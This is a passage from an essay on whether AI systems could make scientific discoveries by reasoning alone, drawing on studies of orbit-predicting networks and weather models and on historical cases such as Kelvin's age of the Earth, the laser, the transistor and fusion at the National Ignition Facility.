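Some of Zhang's marking was rather strict. One wrong prediction failed a whole run, and a model could lose marks for naming a forbidden idea, even to say that it didn't apply. In one Aristotelian run, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber with no air. Zhang counted this as a failure because Aristotle held that a vacuum was impossible, but everyday observations probably couldn't have shown that. Several theories can fit the same dozen observations, so a model shouldn't fail for choosing a different one from the examiner's.

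Zhang says that gravity works normally in Decay World, but under ordinary gravity an object moves faster as its orbit shrinks, so its speed can't also fall by 1% a second. F = mv is also somewhat familiar, since teachers often use something like it to explain what Aristotle got wrong. With only five runs per model in each world, the differences between the three models are uncertain.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

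A model can also predict well without having learned the underlying law. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions, but Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on apples and the Moon. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI system that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force.

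Researchers simulated planets orbiting many different suns and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions became very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A system that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need only a few examples, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

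The model's forces were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them and got a nonsensical law of gravity. The law also changed depending on which solar systems they used, which suggests that the network had learned separate tricks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted when a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits. The paper investigates the role of the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data.

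Vafa and colleagues measured this tendency more generally with what they call an inductive bias probe. In one case, they tested a network trained on the board game Othello, where two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They invented many small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position, and gave the network a few examples of each. A network that had learned to keep track of the board would give the same answer for both sequences, but theirs often didn't. It tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which was all it had needed for its original training.

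The orbit experiment has a similar explanation. The researchers left the small forces between planets out of the simulation, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and rules like Kepler's would have predicted it as well as Newton's law. If the planets had pulled on one another, as Neptune pulls on Uranus, Kepler's rules would have made small errors that only a theory of forces could explain.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can predict accurately without having found a law. But it provides little evidence about whether a language model could find one, because the network received only coordinates. It couldn't read about falling bodies, write out a hypothesis or compare theories. Zhang's models could do all of this and, unlike the network, they often stated the right law but predicted the wrong numbers.

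### Whether language models can make the leap

Zahavy argues that no language model could have thought of the equivalence principle, however good it was at generalising from data and deriving consequences. In his view, the idea took a special kind of abduction, in which Einstein imagined what a person would feel in a falling lift, or in one accelerating through space, and recognised that these feelings were the same as the absence or presence of gravity. A language model could not do this, he argues, because it has only words about falling and no experience of it.

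Zahavy concedes that a model could have noticed the conflict between Newton's gravity and Maxwell's equations, much as a programmer finds a bug. He also thinks that, given Einstein's principles, it could plausibly have derived the equations of general relativity and corrected the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. The equivalence principle was in print before 1911, so on this view Zahavy should expect a good enough language model to pass Hassabis's test.

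To supply the missing experience, he suggests "world models", simulated environments such as DeepMind's Genie in which an AI system can act. It could cut a lift's cable and see what happens. But a simulation can only show what its designers built in or what it learned from its training data. A lift simulated with Newton's laws would show objects floating beside a falling passenger, because those laws already imply that everything falls at the same rate. Any textbook of 1907 stated this in words. Einstein saw what it meant, and it isn't clear that doing so requires a body, real or simulated.

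*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects other objections to Zahavy. One is that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum theory, by assuming that a particle with certain properties carries gravity. His derivation didn't need Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, though Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and quantum theory of that kind didn't exist in 1915.

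Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the idea that matter exchanges light energy only in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. They say he did this because the older theory implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy. No bodily experience was involved, so abduction can't always depend on it, which is a good objection to Zahavy.

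They then offer their own explanation of why language models can't make such leaps. They argue that Planck had to give up a theory that gave an infinite answer, whereas a language model uses no more energy to produce a wrong answer than a right one. They propose that a system can invent a new principle only if it faces a physical penalty for being wrong that grows with the size of its error.

As evidence, they cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on problems of increasing difficulty. One model with 70 billion parameters answered every question correctly when it only had to recall known results, but got 17% right when the problems went well beyond its training. The spread of probabilities over its possible next words, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed. This suggests that the model couldn't detect when a problem was beyond its abilities. The tests don't show that the model would have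 produced better hypotheses if mistakes had used more electricity.

The history also fits their theory less well than they suggest. Planck had good data to work from. In October 1900 he found a formula that matched new measurements of the light from hot objects, and that December he introduced the energy packets to justify it. Historians generally think the infinite answer did little to motivate him, and physicists started calling it a "catastrophe" only about a decade later. The pressures Balani and Panda describe, such as years of failed attempts, are also quite different from a brain using more energy because a belief is false. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this extra energy use in Planck's case, and they haven't tested whether adding a similar penalty would help an AI system.

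Shalyt and colleagues are more cautious. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find that AI has produced examples of the first two kinds but not the third, which includes relativity. They don't think AI lacks creativity, citing recent proofs and counterexamples in mathematics. In their view, a computer can generate any number of new ideas, but it is hard to judge which ones deserve years of work.

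They suggest two reasons why current models may be bad at this. Great physicists seldom write down how they choose their problems, so models have little to learn from. Training also rewards answers that most experts would accept, and a revolutionary idea usually looks wrong to most experts at first. This explanation is plausible for current models, but developers could change how they train them. AI has not yet found a great new principle, but that is weak evidence about the future, because very few people have found one either and models have only recently become able to do research-level physics.

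Historical models could test this judgment separately from the ability to invent theories. For instance, examiners could give a model trained on text up to 1911 a dozen theories of gravity, including Einstein's, Nordström's and several bad ones, and ask which it would spend ten years working on. This would be easier than inventing general relativity, so even a fairly weak model might give informative answers.

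None of the experiments settles who is right. The models trained without relativity are much too weak to show what a superintelligence could do, and the strong models were trained on text that already contains the theory. Removing relativity from a modern model's training data would be very difficult because traces of it appear in many kinds of text, including articles about why satellite navigation needs corrected clocks.

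Invented worlds avoid both problems, but Zhang's are too simple to require a leap like Einstein's. Each Decay World rule fits in a sentence, and some of the F = mv observations nearly state the law. A harder test would describe a world with two well-tested laws that contradict each other in cases nobody there has observed, and would mix those laws in with thousands of irrelevant facts. The examiners would know the true law, so they could check a model's theory by its numerical predictions instead of having another model judge the wording.

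Shalyt and colleagues also support tests with invented worlds. They point out that AI systems might pass these tests and rediscover old theories from old data, yet still find no new principles in real physics. In that case, they say, the remaining theories may be too complicated for anyone to find, or impossible to test, and the AI may not be at fault.

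## Facts that cannot be derived from known laws

An AI system could know every accepted law of physics and still be unable to work out the mass of an electron, or whether it will rain in Leeds three weeks from now. Contingent facts like these include constants in the laws, starting conditions, and accidents of history that later events preserved. A calculation can also go wrong because it omits a cause that nobody has thought of, which is the hardest kind of gap to notice.

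### Constants that physicists have to measure

The Standard Model doesn't specify how heavy most of its particles are. An electron gets its mass from the Higgs field. The mass equals yv/√2, where v is the strength of the field (246 GeV) and y measures how strongly the electron interacts with it. The theory works equally well with any small value of y, so physicists measure the electron's mass, 0.000511 GeV, and calculate y from it, which gives 0.0000029. For the top quark, the heaviest known particle, y is about 0.99, and nobody knows why this is more than 300,000 times the electron's value.

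*Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) counts at least 18 of these free parameters. They are the masses of six quarks and three charged leptons (the electron and the heavier muon and tau), four numbers that describe how quarks change into one another, the strengths of three forces, and two numbers for the Higgs field. Neutrino masses add nine more. Physicists count in slightly different ways, and *Perspectives and Questions* (2025) gives a total of at least 26.

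This gap in the theory matters little in practice. Twenty-seven numbers written to ten digits each fit into fewer than 1,000 bits, and physicists have measured most of them well enough for ordinary purposes. A reasoner could also infer some of them from other measurements. For example, it could infer the electron's mass from the size of a hydrogen atom, because the two are inversely proportional.

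A deeper theory might explain the numbers. *Quark and lepton masses* (2025) describes several attempts to calculate the masses from a smaller set of parameters, but nobody has yet derived all 18. Existing data may contain clues. In the early 1980s the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide added the masses of the electron, muon and tau and divided the total by the square of the sum of their square roots. He proposed that the result should be exactly 2/3, which required a tau mass of 1,777 MeV. The measured value was then about 1,784 MeV, but better measurements in the 1990s gave 1,777.

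That was an impressive prediction, yet nobody has found a convincing reason for the formula. Physicists have tried many combinations of constants, and a few were bound to come close to simple fractions. A superintelligence could try far more, so it would find more coincidences as well as more real patterns.

The electron's mass may also be an accident, with no deeper law to explain it. In 1596 Johannes Kepler looked for such an explanation of the planets' distances from the Sun, and derived them by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the orbits of the six known planets. We now know that the distances depend on how the solar system happened to form, and that there are more than six planets.

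### Starting conditions and the weather

Meteorologists know the laws that govern moving air, but to make a forecast they also need to know what the air is doing now. Their measurements are never perfect, and small errors grow. If errors double every τ days, a forecast stays useful for

T = τ log₂(Δ/δ)

days, where δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose τ is 1.5 days and Δ is 100 times δ. The forecast is then good for about ten days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds 3.3 doublings, or about five days, and so does each further tenfold improvement. An extra month would require measurements a million times better.

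According to this formula, accurate enough measurements could extend a forecast any distance into the future. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that they could not, because errors in small movements of air grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about one cloud spoils the forecast for that cloud within about an hour, then for the storm around it, and eventually for the whole region.

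Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems of one size to systems twice as large. In a simple model of turbulence, each earlier step takes 63% as long as the one after it, so the earlier steps take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.2 days and so on. All the steps together take about 13.5 days, even if there are infinitely many. Eliminating errors at ever smaller scales therefore gains less and less time.

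The popular two-week limit on weather forecasts is not firmly established. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model, and notes that Lorenz later acknowledged that his own 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

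Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They did this repeatedly for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of runs, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill at 33 days.

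Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim argue that the results still show large-scale weather is predictable at least this far ahead. But after four days, the adjusted starting states had reduced the error of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The adjustments probably corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the recorded weather.

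A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this suspicion. The researchers first kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the same weather, which improved the forecasts about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. The method separates errors in the starting state from errors in the model, but it also requires knowing the later weather.

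Lorenz's argument may be untestable with AI models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, tiny errors grow slowly. In the 1-hour version they grow quickly, much as Lorenz expected, and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

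Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the training data leave out most small, fast movements of air. The models learn the average effect of these movements on large weather systems, but not how errors in the small movements spread. Some of the drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 may occur because the 1-hour version takes 24 steps a day, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. But the same pattern appeared in a much simpler artificial system, for which the researchers could supply complete data.

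The limit of weather forecasting may lie well beyond two weeks, but no AI model has reached it. A superintelligence could probably get a more accurate starting state for its forecasts from existing weather stations and satellites, but it still couldn't deduce the position of a cloud that no instrument had observed.

### A code that might have been different

In the 1950s biologists wanted to know how cells use a chain of four kinds of bases to specify a chain of 20 kinds of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Pairs of bases allow only 16 combinations, which is too few, while triplets allow 64. Crick, Griffith and Orgel found an elegant reason why there should be exactly 20 kinds of amino acids, which they described in *Comma-less Codes* (1956) and published in *Codes Without Commas* (1957).

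Crick and colleagues started from the fact that a chain of bases has no spaces to show where each triplet begins. If EAT, ATE and TEA are all words in a language, someone who starts reading EATEATEAT one letter late sees ATE, and someone who starts two letters late sees TEA, so neither would notice the mistake. They proposed that cells avoid this problem because any triplet read from the wrong starting point is meaningless.

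A triplet such as AAA then can't have a meaning, because AAAAAA looks the same from every starting point. That rules out four of the 64. The other 60 fall into groups of three, like EAT, ATE and TEA, and only one in each group can have a meaning. This leaves at most (64 − 4)/3 = 20. They also listed 20 triplets that work together, which was necessary because such a limit can't always be reached. For two-letter words in a four-letter alphabet, the same reasoning gives a maximum of six, but only five are possible.

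In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei refuted the theory. They added RNA made only of the base U to a bacterial extract, which then produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. UUU therefore stood for an amino acid, which the theory did not allow. By 1966 biologists knew that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and the other three mark the end of a protein. The real code is not comma-free, as Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* points out.

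Cells start reading at a particular place and count in threes. Crick and colleagues had considered reading from one end, but set it aside because they had no evidence for or against it. They were fairly modest about their idea. They began their note with Francis Bacon's remark that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument", and ended it by calling the question a nice problem, whether or not it mattered to biology.

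A better reasoner in 1957 would have had good reason to be modest too. George Gamow and Martynas Yčas had already derived the number 20 in a different way, by assuming that the order of the bases in a triplet doesn't matter. As with the predictions of the Higgs boson's mass, getting the right number is weak evidence for a theory when incompatible theories get it too.

But avoiding the mistake would not have revealed the real code. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁴ ways to assign 21 meanings (20 amino acids and "stop") to 64 triplets. In 1968 Crick suggested that the assignments were largely a "frozen accident", meaning that early cells happened to settle on them and any later change would have altered almost every protein at once and killed the cell.

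The genetic code isn't a completely frozen accident. Hayes notes in *Ode to the Code* that some protozoa, bacteria and parts of cells use slightly different codes, so natural selection may have had a chance to improve them. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the standard code with a million random ones and found only one that was better at limiting the harm from errors. A theorist might therefore have predicted that similar triplets would code for similar amino acids. That would have ruled out most possible codes but left far too many to guess the right one.

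### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The British physicist Lord Kelvin assumed that the Earth was once at about 3,900 °C throughout and had cooled by conduction, like a roast taken out of the oven. As the cool outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. If the rise near the surface is G, the age is

t = T²/(πκG²)

where T is the starting temperature and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Measurements underground suggested a G of about 36 °C per kilometre, and κ is about 37 square metres a year. This gives roughly 100 million years.

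The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, but none of the numbers Kelvin used was badly wrong. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) reports that his calculation still gives 24 to 96 million years with modern values. The error came from his assumption that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction.

In 1895 John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed out that if the deep interior can flow, it keeps bringing heat up to the base of a thin solid crust, so the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep. With a crust 50 kilometres thick, Perry found that the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years. The Earth holds enough heat for this. It loses about 4 × 10¹³ watts, and at that rate the whole planet would take more than four billion years to cool by 1,000 degrees.

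Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel to a great depth, so he didn't believe that it could flow. Perry replied that rock might be rigid for short periods and still flow over a billion years, and mentioned mine passages that gradually close up. He also reminded Kelvin of the cobbler's wax that Kelvin liked to show audiences. The wax seemed solid, but within a year corks placed under a layer of it had risen through it and bullets placed on top had sunk.

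Perry also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin responded by citing new experiments in which the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed as they got hotter, while that of rock salt and quartz fell. He had a good case on this point, but it didn't answer the argument about flowing rock.

Perry needed no new measurements, so a better reasoner could have avoided Kelvin's mistake. Kelvin didn't know about radioactive heating inside the Earth, but adding it to his calculation barely changes the answer, although people often blame the mistake on it. If heat moved only by conduction, just the outermost 100 kilometres or so would have had time to affect the surface.

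Kelvin calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years if its energy came from gravity as it shrank. This roughly matched his estimate of the Earth's age and made him more confident of both. In fact, the Sun's energy comes from nuclear fusion, which was unknown at the time.

Kelvin allowed for unknown sources of sunlight when he discussed the future, but gave them too little weight when he discussed the past. In an article in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, published under his earlier name, William Thomson, he wrote that sunlight would not last many million years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us". Scientific American's *The Age of the Sun and the Earth* dates the article to 1862.

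In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin took the possibility more seriously, suggesting that atoms might be "the seats of enormous energies" and that the extreme conditions inside the Sun might release some of them. This was four years before Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat from radioactive decay. Chamberlin had no way to calculate how much energy there was, so he couldn't use his conjecture to work out the Sun's age.

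In 1920, Francis Aston's measurements supplied the missing fact that a helium atom weighs slightly less than four hydrogen atoms. Arthur Eddington soon suggested that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium and radiates the lost mass as energy. The loss is about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass, enough for about ten billion years of sunlight even if the Sun uses only a tenth of its hydrogen.

A superintelligence in 1862 could have noticed that geologists needed far more time than Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age allowed, and concluded that the Sun fairly likely had an unknown source of energy. It would have been much less sure than Kelvin that the Sun was young. But it couldn't have calculated the Sun's real lifetime without something like Aston's measurement.

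### "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued more generally against deriving everything from basic laws. He agreed that all matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could start from them and reconstruct the universe, because large collections of particles behave in ways that the laws for a few particles don't suggest.

One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule has no preferred side. A sugar molecule could in principle turn into its mirror image, but it has so many more atoms that this never happens. The laws that govern molecules treat left and right almost exactly alike, yet living things make their sugars in only one of the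 two forms.

Reductionists such as Steven Weinberg, one of the creators of the Standard Model, reply that this is a point about what people can calculate. In their view, chemistry needs no laws beyond those of physics, and anyone who keeps asking why a substance behaves as it does will eventually reach an explanation in terms of electrons and nuclei. BCS theory, for example, explained the first superconductors without adding a new fundamental law.

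Both sides seem to be right about different things. Much of what surprised Anderson's colleagues would probably not surprise a superintelligence, except where the calculation is too long for any computer. But however well it could calculate, it would find that left-handed and right-handed sugars are equally possible. It would have to observe a living thing, or a record of one, to learn which kind life uses.

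### What is already on record

Such records are more plentiful than ever, which is the strongest reason to doubt that contingent facts are a serious obstacle. The genetic code can't be derived from physics, but today nobody would need Nirenberg's experiment to find it. A reasoner could align a gene's published sequence with its protein's and see which triplet corresponds to which amino acid.

In 2021 Yekaterina Shulgina and Sean Eddy did something similar with more than 250,000 published genomes of bacteria and other single-celled organisms. Their program looked for places where related proteins nearly always have the same amino acid and checked which triplet each genome had there. It found five previously unknown changes to the genetic code. Nobody had examined these public data in this way before.

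Old data can also reveal things that nobody was looking for. In 2007 astronomers found the first known fast radio burst, an intense flash of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second, in data that a telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. A superintelligence could search every sky survey this way and might well find several more kinds of object.

People have also badly underestimated how much they can learn from past records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. AI models do it with about 40 years of data, and they beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. The estimate assumed that forecasters would have to find a past day almost identical to today, whereas AI models learn general patterns that also apply to days outside their training data.

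Some facts are missing from every record. Experiments on how neutrinos change from one kind to another reveal the differences between the squares of their masses, but not the masses themselves, so further analysis of those results cannot determine the masses. Evidence of other facts disappears over time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it could usefully reconstruct only the previous 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecasts. Friction and mixing destroy the traces of earlier weather, so an unrecorded storm soon becomes impossible to reconstruct.

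A fact can also leave a permanent trace that nobody has measured. Uranium in rocks slowly turns into lead, so the proportions of the two reveal a rock's age. In 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood used these proportions to date minerals and got ages of up to 2.2 billion years. The uranium and lead were in the rocks throughout Kelvin's argument with the geologists, but a superintelligence limited to the scientific literature of 1862 would have had no measurements of them.

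## Designing new technology without prototypes

An engineer can often design around an unknown, while a scientist who wants to know the age of the Earth has to deal with the Earth as it is, including whatever is going on deep inside it. A footbridge builder who isn't sure how strong the local timber is can switch to steel or use thicker timber. A beam twice as deep can bear about four times the load, so the bridge would still stand even if the builder's estimate of the timber's strength were four times too high.

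Theory alone should do better at design than at explanation, because a superintelligence would only have to find one device whose behaviour it could predict well enough, rather than predict how every material behaves. It could add a safety margin to cover the remaining uncertainty. But a margin of any size protects only against the kinds of failure that the engineer has thought of. For example, thickening a bridge's beams doesn't help if the river washes away the bank that supports them.

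### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler has developed this way of thinking most fully. He calls it exploratory engineering, and his book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the longest example. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an exploratory design leads only to knowledge of what some future factory could make, whereas an ordinary engineering design leads to a product.

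Drexler requires such designs to rely only on established laws and on materials whose behaviour is well understood. Wherever a calculation is uncertain, the margin has to be larger than the uncertainty, and if no margin is large enough, the designer has to choose another design. A clumsy device is acceptable, because the aim is to show that something at least this good is possible. Accepting a device that wouldn't work ruins the argument, while wrongly rejecting a workable one matters little.

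One precedent is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that a rocket could reach orbit. The speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, and reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. The full rocket must then weigh about eight times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but plausible. Tsiolkovsky couldn't have built the pumps or the engine, but 54 years later a rocket burning kerosene instead of hydrogen put the first satellite in orbit.

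Exploratory engineering does not establish when a device will be built or how to build it. An exploratory engineer can leave the question of how to someone with better tools, but a superintelligence that wanted a working device would have to answer it.

### The laser

Light passing an excited atom can make it give off more light of the same colour in the same direction. An atom in the lower energy state absorbs the light, so a laser normally needs more atoms in the upper state than the lower, a condition called population inversion. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and Charles Townes of Columbia University calculated how much power this would take. They proposed a long, narrow chamber with a mirror at each end, which would favour light travelling along its length. Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, notes that other scientists had already had some of these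 ideas, but Schawlow and Townes combined them and supported them with calculations.

Schawlow and Townes's worked example of a laser used potassium vapour lit by a potassium lamp. Townes asked two students at Columbia to build it, but the vapour darkened the glass, attacked the seals and often caused blowouts. One of the students, Abella (2010), recalls in *More light on ruby laser's history* that they switched to caesium and had measured some amplification by June 1960, but never made a working laser. According to Rigby (2010), in *And then there was light*, nobody has made the potassium laser work as described.

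The first working laser used pink ruby, which Schawlow had publicly dismissed in September 1959. *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, 2010) explains his two reasons. In pink ruby, the light-emitting atoms fall back to their lowest state, where nearly all of them normally are, so a laser would have to lift about half of them out of that state at once. Ruby was also thought to waste most of the light it absorbed. Irwin Wieder had lit one ruby with light from another and inferred from the results that ruby re-emitted only about 1% of the light it absorbed.

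Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories distrusted this figure, measured the efficiency himself and got about 75%. This cut his estimate of the light needed by a factor of 75, but he calculated that he still needed an extremely bright lamp. Other groups had been planning to use steady light. Maiman then read an article about photographic flash lamps, which could briefly be as bright as an object at 8,000 K, compared with about 5,500 K for the Sun's surface. On 16 May 1960 he put a ruby inside a spiral flash lamp and saw the first signs of laser action.

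A better reasoner could have answered Schawlow's first objection without an experiment, because the flash lamps were already on sale and their brightness had been published. The second objection was harder to answer. The only published number, Wieder's indirect estimate, was wrong, and calculating the right one from quantum mechanics would have been difficult because of the computation needed to treat many electrons at once. A good reasoner might have doubted Wieder's estimate, as Maiman did, but replacing it took a measurement.

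The general design of the laser had plenty of margin. After Maiman's announcement, the Bell Labs group ordered the lamp shown in a newspaper photograph. The photograph was of a later prototype with a different lamp, but their laser worked anyway. Abella built a ruby laser in about two months. There were five kinds of laser by the end of 1960, and the dark ruby Schawlow had preferred turned out to work too. Schawlow and Townes were right about lasers in general but wrong about which material would be easy, roughly as we would expect from Drexler's method.

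### The amplifier that should have worked

In April 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs proposed an amplifier with no moving parts and no vacuum tube. He would place a metal plate close to a thin film of semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity only moderately well. A voltage on the plate would draw extra electrons into the film, making it conduct better, so a weak signal on the plate could control a stronger current in the film. He calculated that the effect would be large enough to be useful. He and his colleagues tested it several times with silicon and germanium films, and every test failed.

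Shockley asked John Bardeen to check his calculations. By March 1946 Bardeen had an explanation, according to Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*. The voltage did draw electrons into the film, but they got stuck in "surface states" at the semiconductor's surface and carried no current.

These traps can ruin the device even when they are rare. The strongest electric field that air can withstand, about three million volts per metre, draws only about 17 billion electrons to each square centimetre of the surface. A silicon surface has nearly 800 trillion atoms in the same area. If about one surface atom in 50,000 supplied a trap of the right energy, the traps could hold all the extra electrons.

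Most of what Shockley needed to know was already on record. Bardeen (1956), in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, says that theorists had predicted surface states might exist, and Shockley himself had published a paper about them in 1939. Surface states also explained some puzzling measurements of diodes made by pressing a metal point against a semiconductor, such as why the choice of metal mattered much less than the accepted theory implied. A better reasoner could have connected the prediction with these measurements in 1945 and warned that the amplifier might fail. It could hardly have calculated how many surface states a real film would have, since that depends on how the surface is prepared.

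Nobody would have learned from the warning how to get rid of the traps, either. In November 1947 Walter Brattain found that he could neutralise their effect by dipping the semiconductor in a conducting liquid. A month later he and Bardeen made the first transistor, partly by accident. Brattain had laid gold on a piece of germanium, thinking that a layer of oxide separated them, but the two were touching. The current changed in the opposite direction from what they expected. Positive charges were flowing from the gold into the germanium, and Bardeen and Brattain used this effect instead of Shockley's.

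Shockley's own device did not work until 1959. The Computer History Museum's *1960* credits John Atalla and Dawon Kahng, who found that a layer of oxide grown on silicon by heating removed most of the surface states. Nearly all computer chips now use transistors of this type, so Shockley's principle was sound, but making it useful took 14 years of work on materials.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

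Kelly listed fusion reactors among the things nobody could invent by thought alone, and the National Ignition Facility in California is good evidence for his claim. It fires 192 laser beams into a gold cylinder about a centimetre long. The hot gold gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a capsule two millimetres wide and drive the rest inwards at nearly 400 km/s. If this squeezes the hydrogen inside hard enough, fusion begins at the centre and the heat sets off the surrounding fuel, a process called ignition.

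The designers of the fusion experiments at the National Ignition Facility had some of the most detailed simulations in physics, which predicted that a campaign from 2009 to 2012 would achieve ignition. The fusion should have released more than a million joules, but the best attempts released a few thousand.

No law of physics was missing from the simulations. What they left out or treated too roughly was a collection of details:

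- A plastic film, less than a thousandth of the thickness of a human hair in some versions, held the capsule in place. X-ray pictures later showed that it left a much deeper scar in the imploding shell than the designers had expected.
- Where laser beams crossed, energy passed from one to another, and some light scattered back out of the cylinder. The X-rays were therefore weaker and less even than in the simulations.
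- Small bumps on the capsule grew faster than expected as it shrank.

These details matter because the capsule has to shrink to about a thirtieth of its original radius. If one side travels 1% further than the other, the difference is about 30% of the final radius. The designers couldn't add a margin because they were already using nearly all the energy the laser could deliver, so under Drexler's approach they would have rejected the design.

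Some of this could have been known in advance. Everyone knew the film was there, and smaller lasers had already shown problems with scattered light. In 2005 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, judged that early success was possible but unlikely. Later three-dimensional simulations that included the film and other known flaws came much closer to the measured results. But the designers had learned from the failed shots which flaws to include, and the computers of 2009 couldn't have handled all of them in full detail.

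Over the next decade the team changed the capsule from plastic to diamond, made its filling tube thinner and learned to adjust the balance between the beams. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.3 million joules, but attempts to repeat it released at most half as much. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 million joules from 2.05 million joules of laser light. A model had estimated beforehand that this shot had a better than 70% chance of ignition, but it could predict the result only because data from earlier shots had been used to correct the simulations.

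### Gravitational-wave detectors found by search

Optics is much easier to simulate. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime, made for example by two colliding black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending the halves down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, which changes how the two beams combine when they return.

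Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, estimate that ten optical elements, such as lasers and mirrors, allow more than 100 million layouts, far more than anyone could try. They made the search manageable by starting with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that contains many layouts at once. Making a mirror fully transparent removes it from the design, so a computer can move from one layout to another by adjusting the grid gradually. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

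Their program improved thousands of starting points in parallel and then removed the parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for each task. The best gains in simulation were:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain in sensitivity |
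|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

For neutron stars, the average gain was a factor of 4.1. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

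Many of the designs feed light into the arms from the far ends instead of through a central beam splitter, and the researchers could work out afterwards why this helps. The best all-purpose design resembles a method of reducing quantum noise that physicists had already proposed on paper but neglected, so the search partly rediscovered it.

These gains are for laser noise and quantum noise. Krenn and colleagues also calculated the noise from heat in the mirror coatings and found it unacceptably high in the simplified designs that used short cavities. They largely fixed the problem by rerunning the optimisation with every cavity required to be at least five metres long. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings to get its full benefit at low frequencies. Other designs shine intense light on ten-gram mirrors, which would be hard to keep cool.

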